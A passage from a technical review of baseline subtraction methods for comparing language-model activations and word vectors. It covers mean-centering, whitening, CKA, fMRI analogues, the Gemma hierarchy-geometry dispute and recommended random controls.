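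The formula assumes that each class has equal weight. If a researcher instead pools all the examples outside the class, the vector points away from the sample mean, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − w), where w is the class's share of the examples.

### Reference text and matched prompts

A reference mean is the average activation over inputs that are not part of the comparison, such as ordinary text or a set of neutral words. Subtracting it assumes that these inputs represent what the researcher considers normal.

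Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used neutral words as the baseline when testing whether Claude models can report a concept that an experimenter adds to their activations. To obtain a vector for a word such as "aquariums", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the activation at the colon just before its answer. He then subtracted the average activation at the same colon when the prompt contained one of 100 other words, such as "desks", "gondolas" and "honey". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also pairs concrete nouns with a large set of baseline words.

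Subtracting the baseline removes the template's contribution, even though the baseline is fixed, because the baseline words appear in the same template as the concept words. Some error remains because the list of baseline words is finite. If the words are unrelated and their deviations from the true average are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the average of 100 baseline words gives any two concept vectors a cosine of about 0.01. Under the same assumptions, subtracting the mean of Lindsey's 50 concept words instead would give a cosine of −0.02.

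The choice of baseline words also affects what remains after subtraction. Lindsey's baseline words are common nouns, mostly plural, but he also studied verbs, countries and famous people. With this baseline, a vector for "Albert Einstein" would include whatever distinguishes names from common nouns, which might be part of why vectors for famous people look alike, if they do. Lindsey also notes that the negative of a concept vector has no obvious meaning, since it points from one word toward the average of many.

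Subtracting an average over ordinary text removes what activations have in common across all text, but not what the template adds. In the LessWrong study, the activations from the 20 prompts would still share whatever distinguishes a final "is" from a typical token.

A matched contrast prompt is the narrowest baseline. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracts one activation from the other:

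v = x(prompt with the property) − x(prompt without it)

Lindsey obtained an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. This isolates capitalization only if nothing else differs between the prompts, but tokenizers usually also split text in capitals into more tokens. Averaging over many pairs of prompts reduces the effect of accidental differences, but not of those that recur in every pair.

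*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) extends the matching to six emotions. Each scenario appears in six versions, one per emotion, and the researchers subtract the mean of the six from each version. They then average the results for each emotion, subtract the overall mean and scale the vectors to length 1. If every scenario has all six versions, subtracting only the overall mean would give exactly the same emotion vectors. The matching helps because every emotion appears with the same scenarios, so the scenarios' average contribution cancels either way. Subtracting each scenario's mean makes a difference only if versions are missing or the researcher compares individual activations.

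The paper treats the mean of the six versions as neutral because steering with the vectors produces the intended emotions. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because a vector that distinguishes joy from five other emotions could produce joy even if the average of all six is far from neutral.

### Separate means and robust centers

If the activations come from several populations with different offsets, subtracting a single mean leaves those differences in place. The researcher can instead subtract from each activation the mean of its own population, such as all activations from the same token position, language or cluster. This assumes that differences between the population means are irrelevant.

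Subtracting a separate mean for each token position removes whatever the model adds at a particular position in any text, such as the first token. If the stories in a sample all become more dramatic toward the end, it also removes that shared trend. Subtracting a separate mean for each language removes the average difference between English and Finnish activations, which is useful for testing whether translations have similar representations. But if the English texts are about sport and the Finnish ones about politics, it also removes the average difference due to topic.

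Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, find the populations with k-means, subtract each cluster's mean, and then remove the cluster's leading principal components. In clusters of punctuation marks and common words such as "the", the removed components mostly reflected sentence structure, which can be similar in sentences with different meanings, such as "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing."

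In verbs, the removed directions carried information about tense. Before the removal, two uses of a verb in GPT-2 were closer on average if they shared a tense but not a meaning (a distance of 48.2) than if they shared a meaning but not a tense (50.9). Afterwards, both distances were about 9.5. The removal helps someone studying word meaning but discards information that someone studying grammar would want. Subtracting cluster means also makes it harder to compare clusters, because it centers them all on the same point.

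A median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately, so it depends on the choice of axes. The geometric median does not. It is the point b with the smallest total distance to all the inputs:

‖x₁ − b‖ + … + ‖xₙ − b‖

In the earlier example of nineteen vectors of length 1 and one of length 10, subtracting the mean gave the nineteen a false cosine similarity of 0.16. Subtracting the geometric median instead gives them a cosine of −0.05, about the same as if the outlier had length 1. However, the geometric median makes unequal group sizes a bigger problem. With groups of 15 and 5, the sample mean contains 75% of the large group's shared part and the geometric median contains about 82%, so subtracting the median would make the large group's members look even less alike.

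### Removing or rescaling whole directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that word vectors have a shared component, with a length between a sixth and a half of the average vector's, and that a few directions still dominate after its removal. These directions largely reflected how frequent a word is. Mu and Viswanath therefore subtract the mean and also remove the first D principal components, u₁ to u_D:

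x′ = d − (u₁ · d)u₁ − … − (u_D · d)u_D, where d = x − m

As a rule of thumb, they set D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or 3 for 300-dimensional vectors. The last step of their published algorithm has x inside the parentheses instead of the centered vector d, which leaves a constant offset unless the mean is perpendicular to the removed directions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) describes the same method with the centered vector.

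The method assumes that the strongest directions are irrelevant, which may be true for an entire vocabulary but false for a small sample. In the earlier example with four equal groups of prompts, the first three principal components are exactly the differences between the groups and contain 53% of the variance. Removing them leaves a cosine of −0.25 between two prompts from the same group and 0 between two from different groups, so prompts from the same group look less alike than prompts from different groups. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the rule of thumb would remove about 8 of the 19 components that twenty prompts can have.

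Mu and Viswanath stress that they compute the directions from the whole vocabulary. Earlier work computed the first principal component from the sentences being compared, so that component may represent what is typical of one kind of text, such as news headlines or tweets.

Liu and colleagues object that removing components is all or nothing, which can leave noise in or discard information. They instead multiply the component along each direction by 1/(1 + α²λ), where λ is the variance along that direction. Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and increasing α shrinks the components toward zero.

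A different approach is to take the directions from neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues did this because their emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and kept enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed these from each emotion vector v. If the columns of U are the components, the formula is:

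v′ = v − UUᵀv

Removing the main directions of neutral text assumes that they contain nothing relevant to emotion. If neutral texts vary in politeness, for example, this step could remove part of what distinguishes gratitude from anger. Khan and colleagues warn that it may discard useful information about sentiment, so they analyze the vectors both with and without the step. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings hold without it.

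Studies use different neutral texts. Khan and colleagues used 12,810 examples labeled neutral, while *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 40 stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had to reconstruct the neutral texts because Sofroniew and colleagues had not published theirs. The number of directions removed under the 50% threshold can also vary. It may be only one or two in a model like Qwen3-8B, where two components cover 98% of the variance.

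Removing the main directions of neutral text also does not replace subtracting a mean. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* averages the activations for each emotion and removes the neutral directions, but does not separately subtract a mean. Principal component analysis normally centers the neutral activations first, so the directions it finds describe how neutral texts differ from one another. Removing those directions can leave much of the component that neutral and emotional texts share.

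Standardization rescales each coordinate j after centering, by dividing by its standard deviation sⱼ:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ

Standardization prevents a few very large coordinates from dominating the cosine. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) reviews conflicting findings on whether such coordinates are essential to a model's performance or affect only a few abilities. Standardization also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. With twenty inputs, each standard deviation sⱼ is uncertain by roughly 16% if the values follow a bell curve.

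Whitening multiplies the centered vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the coordinates' variances and covariances. This gives all directions equal variance. It assumes that a direction's variance does not indicate its importance. The table shows the factor by which some of these methods multiply the components along directions with different variances after centering.

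| Method | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing the first principal component | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, α = 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Whitening | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

Only whitening enlarges the weak directions. If the direction with variance 0.01 is noise, whitening makes it as prominent as the strongest signal.

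### How the choice changes which inputs look similar

Suppose a model represents four texts with three coordinates. The first measures how political the text is, the second how formal it is, and the third is an offset of 30 that the model adds to any text:

- A = (3, 6, 30), very political and very formal
- B = (1, 2, 30), slightly political and slightly formal
- C = (1, 6, 30), slightly political and very formal
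- D = (3, 2, 30), very political and slightly formal

Ordinary text has a mean of (0, 0, 30), and its main direction of variation is formality. The mean of the four texts is (2, 4, 30). The table shows which text looks most similar to A under three baselines.

| Baseline | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | Cosine of A and D | Most similar to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.992 | C |
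| Mean of ordinary text | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | B |
| Mean of the four texts | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 | C |
| Mean of the four texts, then formality removed | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | D |

Each answer is correct for a different question. A and B differ from ordinary text in the same direction, although A differs three times as much. A is above the set's average on both properties and B is below it on both, so compared with that average they look like opposites. Without formality, only politics is left, and A and D are equally political.

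Results based on the sample mean depend on the other texts in the set. Adding a fifth text, E = (−8, −6, 30), moves the mean to (0, 2, 30) and changes the cosine between A and B from −1 to 0.6, although neither A nor B has changed. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius similarly compare centering to fine-tuning on the target data, since every item contributes to the mean. Centered cosines from studies that use different sets of inputs therefore cannot be compared directly.

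Subtracting the mean of ordinary text, (0, 0, 30), keeps the cosine between A and B at 1 whatever else is in the set. But if all four texts follow a template that adds 10 to the third coordinate, this subtraction leaves the 10 in place, and A's cosines with B, C and D become 0.93, 0.99 and 0.95. All the texts look alike again, and C is again the most similar to A. Subtracting the sample mean removes the 10, so the results with that baseline do not change. A reference mean computed from other texts in the same template, as in Lindsey's study, also removes the 10, and it does not depend on which texts are being compared.

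### The centering inside CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks, or two layers, represent the same n inputs. The two can have different numbers of coordinates because CKA compares tables of dot products. Let K and L be the two tables, and let H be the matrix that subtracts an average, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Then:

CKA = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖)

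Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖HKH‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *SOTAlign* (2026) shows that CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two centered tables, each treated as one long vector. It also shows that, for ordinary dot products, the double centering described earlier (HKH) is equivalent to subtracting the sample mean from the activations before taking the dot products.

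Without this step, CKA would be almost useless for activations with a large shared component. Suppose two networks each sort the same twenty prompts into four equal groups, as in the earlier example, but the groupings overlap as little as possible. The raw dot products are all between 98 and 100, so the cosine between the two uncentered tables is above 0.9999. Centering lowers it to 0.42. Even 0.42 is misleadingly high, because it comes entirely from the diagonals of the tables, which contain each prompt's dot product with itself.

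CKA subtracts the sample mean, so its value also depends on which inputs are in the set, and it is unaffected by differences in the part of the activations that all inputs share. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a more general centering operation that can weight the inputs unequally. With equal weights, it is the same as CKA's.

Researchers also compare networks with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses tables of dissimilarities. RSA and CKA usually give different numbers. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centering step. A disagreement between the two methods may therefore reflect the choice of baseline rather than a difference between the networks.

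### Subtracting a score instead of a vector

The adjustment that Ethayarajh made for anisotropy subtracts a baseline from the similarity scores and not from the activations. He estimated the baseline separately for each layer, from 1,000 randomly sampled word representations:

adjusted similarity = average cosine for the same word − average cosine for random words

If random words in a layer have an average cosine of 0.99 and uses of the same word have an average cosine of 0.95, the adjusted similarity is −0.04. Uses of the same word are then less alike than random words, even though a cosine of 0.95 alone would make them seem nearly identical.

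Subtracting a layer's baseline from its cosine similarities leaves the vectors and the angles between them unchanged. It lowers every score in the layer by the same amount, so it cannot change which pairs are most similar or reveal groups that the raw cosines do not, whereas subtracting a vector from the activations can do both. Mean-centering also forces the vectors to sum to zero, which makes unrelated groups look like opposites. Subtracting from the scores does not have this effect.

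The main limitation of subtracting a baseline cosine is that the adjusted score cannot exceed one minus the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer, random words already have a cosine close to 1, so the adjusted score cannot rise far above 0. A drop in the adjusted score from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a rising baseline rather than a change in how the model represents the word.

In the example with four equal groups, the average cosine over all pairs is 0.982. Subtracting it changes the cosine within groups from 0.99 to 0.008 and the cosine between groups from 0.98 to −0.002, so the gap is still 0.01. Dividing these differences by one minus the baseline gives 0.44 and −0.12, close to the 0.41 and −0.18 from mean-centering. The results agree this well only because the example meets the conditions under which mean-centering just changes the scale.

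## Simulations and random controls

In a simulation, the researcher decides which inputs are alike and can check whether subtraction recovers that structure or adds structure that wasn't there. With a random control, the researcher removes the structure from real data and checks whether the result still appears. Some of the clearest examples of both come from brain imaging.

### Faces and houses

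Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records responses in many voxels (small cubes of brain tissue). Neuroscientists call the list of responses to one condition, such as looking at faces, a pattern, and they compare patterns much as other researchers compare activation vectors. Before correlating patterns from separate scanning runs, many neuroscientists subtract each voxel's average response across all conditions, usually calculated separately for each run or set of runs.

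Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) tested mean subtraction on simulated data in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. They generated responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two datasets, representing the even and odd runs of an experiment. The two face patterns had a correlation of 0.7, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.3. The 0.3 represents a common activation pattern, which arises because some voxels respond strongly to everything. Only faces therefore produced a reliable response of their own, since the two house patterns were no more alike than a house pattern and a face pattern.

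After subtraction, faces and houses had a correlation of −1 within each run, as any two centered items must. Across runs, houses now appeared exactly as reliable as faces. Subtracting the mean of two patterns F and H leaves half of F − H for faces and its opposite for houses, so every correlation across runs compares F₁ − H₁ with F₂ − H₂, apart from the sign. If all the patterns have the same variance, that correlation is:

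(0.7 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3) / (2 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.4/1.4 = 0.29

The false reliability of houses shrinks quickly as the number of conditions grows. In the table, the added conditions, like houses, have no reliable response of their own. The last row shows the correct answer, which comes from removing only the common pattern.

| What the researcher subtracts | Faces with faces | Houses with houses | Faces with houses |
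|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean of 2 conditions | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Mean of 4 conditions | 0.43 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Mean of 10 conditions | 0.51 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Common pattern only | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Garrido and colleagues conclude that one inference is still valid after subtraction. If patterns from the same condition correlate more strongly across runs than patterns from different conditions, the brain region discriminates between the conditions. The inference is valid because subtracting the same baseline from the face and house patterns doesn't change the difference between them.

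After mean subtraction, a positive correlation between two house patterns also no longer shows that houses produce a reliable response. A negative correlation between faces and houses does not show that the region represents them as opposites, although some earlier studies interpreted it that way. The correlations do not measure how similar two conditions are, because each correlation now depends on all the conditions. Subtracting the mean can also change the ranking of the correlations, especially if one condition varies much more across voxels than the others.

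They advise using the original data without subtraction. They allow exceptions, including data in which all the conditions are extremely similar. Many language models fit that exception, with average cosines above 0.9, so the advice is harder to follow for them, though the limits on interpretation still apply.

### Modeling the common pattern

The mean also contains part of what is specific to each condition. Measuring the common pattern separately, in a control condition that shares only the nonspecific part, can address this, but *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* (Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues, 2011) showed that it introduces a different error.

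They simulated three stimuli with five trials each, again over 100 voxels. The true correlations between the stimulus-specific patterns were 0, −0.2 and 0.8. Each specific pattern had a variance of 1, and the noise in a single trial had a variance between 0.5 and 10. Averaging over the five trials reduces the noise but does not eliminate it, so with the noisiest data a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.8/(1 + 10/5), or about 0.27. Adding a common pattern with a variance of 4 made all the correlations strongly positive.

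Subtracting the average of a control condition removed most of this, but the correlations were still too high, and the error grew with the noise. The control average is itself noisy, so subtracting it adds the same random vector to every stimulus. If the control also has five trials, two unrelated stimuli have an expected correlation of 0.08 with the least noise and 0.40 with the most. Subtracting a noisy mean from other data therefore makes unrelated stimuli look similar, whereas subtracting their own mean tends to make them look opposed.

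Diedrichsen and colleagues avoid subtraction. Their model treats each measured pattern as the sum of a common component, a stimulus-specific component and noise. It estimates the variance of each component over voxels and the covariance between the stimulus-specific components, rather than the components themselves. The true correlations follow from these estimates. In the simulation, the model recovered them at every noise level, with or without a common pattern.

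The model must assume that the common component is uncorrelated with the specific ones. Without a control condition, the researcher must also assume that some pair of stimuli is unrelated. Otherwise, if all the patterns are similar, a strong common component and real similarity among the stimuli would explain the data equally well. Applying the model to a language model would also require several wordings of each prompt to serve as trials.

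### The dispute over global signal regression

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about scans of people at rest. They correlate the activity of brain regions over time, and most of the raw correlations are positive. Many researchers therefore use linear regression to remove the global signal, the average time course of all voxels, from each voxel. Unlike in mean-centering, each voxel loses its own multiple of the average. But the result is similar, because the regression coefficients between any region and all the voxels then average exactly zero.

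A 2005 study that used this step reported that the resting brain has two large networks with opposing activity. In 2009, Kevin Murphy and coworkers showed that the step forces negative correlations to appear, and they advised against it. Michael Fox and coworkers confirmed the mathematics that year, but found that this effect could not explain several features of the two networks. They also found that the step made the correlations match the brain's anatomy more closely. Murphy and Fox later reviewed the evidence together in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017).

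Simulations support the critics of global signal regression, which creates negative correlations in simulated data that had none. In one simulation, it also created differences between two groups in regions where the groups were the same. In people with electrodes on the surface of the brain, some of the negative correlations in the scans were missing from the electrical recordings. The global signal contains brain activity as well as the effects of breathing and movement. For example, caffeine weakens the signal while raising electrical measures of alertness.

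Some negative correlations appear even without removing the global signal. Awake rats show one between the amygdala and part of the frontal cortex whether or not researchers remove the signal. Anesthetized rats do not show it even after removal. Murphy and Fox point out that the mathematics fixes only the average. It does not determine which regions have negative correlations, or whether the same negative correlations appear in different people.

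They conclude that the choice depends on the question, and compare the data to ripples on a windy pond. Someone who wants to know the wind's direction needs the ripples that cover the whole pond, but someone looking for where a pebble fell may need to remove them.

More recent evidence is also mixed. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, found that the regression did not alter connectivity derived from electrical recordings. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines* reports stronger associations between brain connectivity and behavior when researchers combined the regression with certain other corrections. But *A new fMRI quality metric using multi-echo information* reports that the regression made scans worse at predicting people's traits. In that study, heartbeat and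 breathing explained only about 20% of the global signal's variance on average, which suggests that the regression also removes brain activity.

*Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* uses a model of the mouse cortex to suggest why particular regions are negatively correlated in mice after the subtraction. If this explanation is right, where the negative values appear tells us something about the brain, even though the subtraction guarantees that some values will be negative. Similarly, with centered activations, a single negative cosine between two topics is not very informative, but a pattern that recurs with new prompts needs an explanation.

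### Simplices from random words

A dispute about language models shows what can happen when the first version of a study lacks such controls. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output embeddings of Google's Gemma-2B model, one vector for each of its 256,000 tokens. They subtracted the mean of all these vectors and whitened them with their covariance, aiming to make concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, perpendicular to each other.

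They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each concept, they looked for a direction in which its words have nearly equal values and stand apart from other words. The resulting concept vector is similar to the average of the words' output vectors. They made two main claims about these vectors:

- The vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular part. For example, mammal − animal is perpendicular to animal.
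- The vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical LessWrong post, applied the same code to other lists of words. One list had five categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated words. These categories also formed simplices and had the same perpendicular directions. Another list grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. The words for joy had values around zero along the sadness direction, rather than the negative values expected for opposites. Replacing Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones gave the same geometry.

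The critics explain this with an invented hierarchy. Suppose there are only six tokens, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, with length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a "lant" as well. With averages as concept vectors, blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a. Then:

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The made-up hierarchy passes the test because a, b and c all have the same dot product with their average. The average of any subset of them has that dot product too, so subtracting the broader average always leaves a vector perpendicular to it. The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but the average is correct under Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector's length.

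Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its output vectors perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, which is close enough for the argument to hold approximately. The simplices appear for the same reason as in the earlier examples: averages of unrelated vectors are all about equally far apart.

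### What the authors' reply rescues

Park replied on LessWrong that the original experiments did lack baselines, and pointed to a new version of the paper that added several. He also objected that the critics had plotted words for joy without computing a concept vector for joy. When he computed one from their lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so these vectors were far from perpendicular.

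A positive cosine between joy and sadness is unsurprising when the baseline is the mean of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting that mean does not remove what distinguishes emotion words from other words, so both vectors still contain it. The critics expected a negative value, which would make more sense if the baseline were the mean of the emotion words.

The new version first replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between child − parent and parent is then far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not explain the result. This control is weaker than it looks, because the vector child − parent contains the parent with a minus sign. If the two concepts are unrelated and their vectors equally long, the cosine is −0.71. A value near zero shows that the child's vector contains the parent's, but the lants and bleggs would pass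 this test too.

The second control shuffles the output vectors among the words but keeps the nested lists. A child concept might then consist of the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent might consist of those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The directions were still perpendicular after the shuffle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nested lists alone can produce perpendicular directions, and derive this result in an appendix.

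The third control used concept vectors computed from a random 70% of each concept's words, sampled independently for parent and child. The cosines stayed close to zero with Gemma's real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. Independent sampling leaves some of the child's sampled words out of the parent's sample, and after shuffling, those words have nothing else in common with the parent. For perpendicular word vectors of equal length, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many, so the reported value is about what chance would produce.

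An important part of the first claim therefore still holds when the data are split. The words of a WordNet concept share a real component in Gemma's output vectors, and any large sample of the words captures it. However, part of the perpendicularity follows from how the vectors are defined. If the child lists together make up the parent list, and the concept vectors are plain averages, then the average dot product of child − parent with parent, weighted by the number of words in each child list, must be zero. The dot products for individual children don't have to be close to zero, so it is informative that they are.

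Two other tests in the paper are easier to interpret:

- **Held-out words.** Park and colleagues computed each concept vector from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words scored close to 0 as well.
- **Sibling concepts.** Neither of the lists for mammal and bird contains the other, so nesting cannot make their vectors similar. In the real data, concepts that are close in WordNet had similar vectors, whereas shuffled siblings were almost perpendicular.

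The paper also reports the effect of adding the animal − plant vector to Gemma's final activation. This raises the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changes those of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. These changes are dot products between the added vector and the output vectors, so they are the same in every context and describe the same geometry again. The concept vectors for this test came from the complete word lists, so nesting alone would also keep the reptile–mammal change near zero.

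In the reply, Park says that the paper's contribution is to give concept vectors a length, from which the shapes follow. He does not dispute that random categories form simplices, so a simplex is still not evidence that a category is meaningful. The size of the simplex would be more informative than its shape. A whitened Gemma vector has a typical length of about 45, and the average of 100 unrelated vectors has a length of about 4.5. If the vectors for 100 words shared a component that made up 10% of their squared length, their average would have a length of about 15.

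Whether the directions are perpendicular also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centered the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. The finding therefore applies to Gemma's output vectors under one particular metric, and provides little evidence about the activations inside the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

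### A hierarchy from word counts

Even a result that passes these controls may have a simple cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much of the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, after correcting for how common each word is. In their data, the co-occurrence score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words:

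score = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps)

Each additional step multiplies the score by about 0.29. The predicted score is 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart through "animal", and 0.014 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

Word2vec, an older method, learns a vector for each word from its neighbors in text. The dot products between these vectors approximately reproduce the co-occurrence scores, which links the scores to geometry. Nava and Wyart worked out the main directions of variation for words in a regular tree, where every concept has two children. All the words have the same sign in the first direction, so it is largely a shared component of the kind mean-centering removes. The next direction separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish.

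The broad divisions come first because they affect more words. In a tree of seven words with "organism" at the top, the formula gives a variance of 2.7 to the direction that separates plants from animals and 1.8 to the one that separates birds from fish.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did with the vectors shuffled among the words. The match in Gemma held with and without whitening. They also repeated Park and colleagues' test, with the same 70% split, on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines between child − parent and parent were again close to but not exactly zero, and shuffled parents gave clearly different values.

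The curve contains no information about how a language model uses the concepts "animal" and "mammal", so perpendicular directions are not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart write that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their experiments show that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, but they do not rule out that training to predict text also contributes. The theory does not yet cover how transformers learn.

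### Controls for a study of activations

These cases suggest four controls for groups that appear after subtraction, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any labels would fit these inputs equally well | The groups differ in wording or token count |
| Random word sets of equal size | Any collection of words would form this shape | The words share something other than the intended concept |
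| Split data | The result depends on a few particular inputs | Both halves have the same flaw |
| Separately estimated mean | The items' own mean made them look opposed | Errors in the new mean make them look similar |

To make a shuffled-label control, the researcher keeps the activations and group sizes, reassigns the labels at random many times, and repeats every step that uses the labels. If the groups are nested, the shuffled groups must be nested too, or the control will miss the effect that Park and colleagues found. Shuffling only among prompts with the same number of tokens also rules out token count as the cause.

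The labels must not come from the data being tested. In the GPT-2 study, the researcher noticed the division between abstract and concrete topics only after centering. There are 92,378 ways to split 20 prompts into two groups of ten, and someone looking for a pattern will notice one that separates the activations well. Even an accidental division would then look impressive compared with random relabelings. A fair test would define the abstract and concrete labels first and then apply them to new prompts.

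Random word sets need to be the same size as the real ones because averaging shortens unrelated vectors. The average of 25 unrelated vectors is about twice as long as the average of 100. The random sets should also match the real ones in word frequency, since one of the strongest directions in many sets of word vectors tracks frequency. If the averages of the random sets form a simplex of the same size as the real categories do, the simplex is not evidence for the categories.

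Splitting the data is most useful when the researcher chooses the groups or computes the concept vectors on one half and tests them on the other. For prompts, the halves should preferably differ in template as well as wording. But splitting does not correct a bad baseline. In Garrido and colleagues' example, the response to houses looked reliable across two separate datasets because the same subtraction had added the reversed face response to both.

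A separately estimated mean should come from enough other prompts in the same template. If the baseline prompts and the items are all unrelated, and their activations differ from the true mean by vectors of equal length, subtracting a mean of k baseline prompts gives any two items a false cosine of 1/(k + 1), which is 0.17 for five prompts and 0.05 for twenty. The researcher can also divide the baseline prompts into two sets and subtract the mean of one set from the first item and the mean of the other from the second. The two items then share no baseline error, so the dot product of unrelated items is zero on average.

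## Tests against human judgements and known categories

To test whether subtraction makes the similarities more accurate, researchers score them before and after subtraction against an independent reference, such as people's ratings of how similar two words are or an agreed list of categories. Random controls can show that a grouping is not an accident of the procedure, but they cannot show that accuracy improved.

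The usual score for ratings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Papers often multiply it by 100, as in the figures below. Because the score depends only on order, it changes only if mean-centering reorders the pairs by similarity, not if it merely stretches the scale.

### Word vectors

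Mu and Viswanath tested All-but-the-Top, which subtracts the mean and removes the leading principal components, on published vectors from word2vec and GloVe, two methods that learn one vector per word from large amounts of text. The word2vec vectors have an average length of 2.04, and their mean has a length of 0.69. For GloVe, the figures are 8.30 and 3.15. If all the vectors in each set had the same length, their average cosine would be only 0.11 for word2vec and 0.14 for GloVe, far below the averages for most language models. Results for word vectors may therefore not carry over to activations.

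"All-but-the-Top" removed three principal components from word2vec vectors and two from GloVe vectors. These components largely reflect word frequency. People judging whether two words are similar in meaning probably pay little attention to how common the words are, so there is reason to expect that removing the components improves agreement with human judgements.

The table shows some of the results. The first three rows are rank correlations with human ratings. The last three are purity scores, the percentage of words that k-means put in the correct category.

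| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65, the oldest set of ratings | 76.08 | 78.34 | 76.96 | 74.36 |
| RW, rare words | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| SimLex, strict similarity | 44.20 | 45.10 | 40.83 | 44.97 |
| ap, 402 words in 21 categories | 54.43 | 57.72 | 64.18 | 65.42 |
| battig, 83 words in 10 categories | 71.97 | 81.71 | 86.59 | 86.59 |
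| esslli, 44 words in 6 categories | 75.00 | 84.09 | 81.82 | 81.82 |

Across the seven sets of ratings, scores rose by an average of 1.0 for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. GloVe's score on RG65 fell by 2.6, though Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent.

The large gains in purity come from only a few words, about eight in battig and four in esslli. K-means can also find different clusters from different starting centers, so chance could explain part of the gains. In further tests with vectors of 300 to 1,000 dimensions, purity rose in 18 of 24 cases, stayed the same in three and fell by 5 to 11 points in the other three.

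K-means uses Euclidean distances, which subtracting the same mean from every vector doesn't change. Unless Mu and Viswanath rescaled the vectors first, any real gain in cluster purity must come from removing the principal components. The gains on human ratings could come from subtracting the mean or removing the components, because both change cosines.

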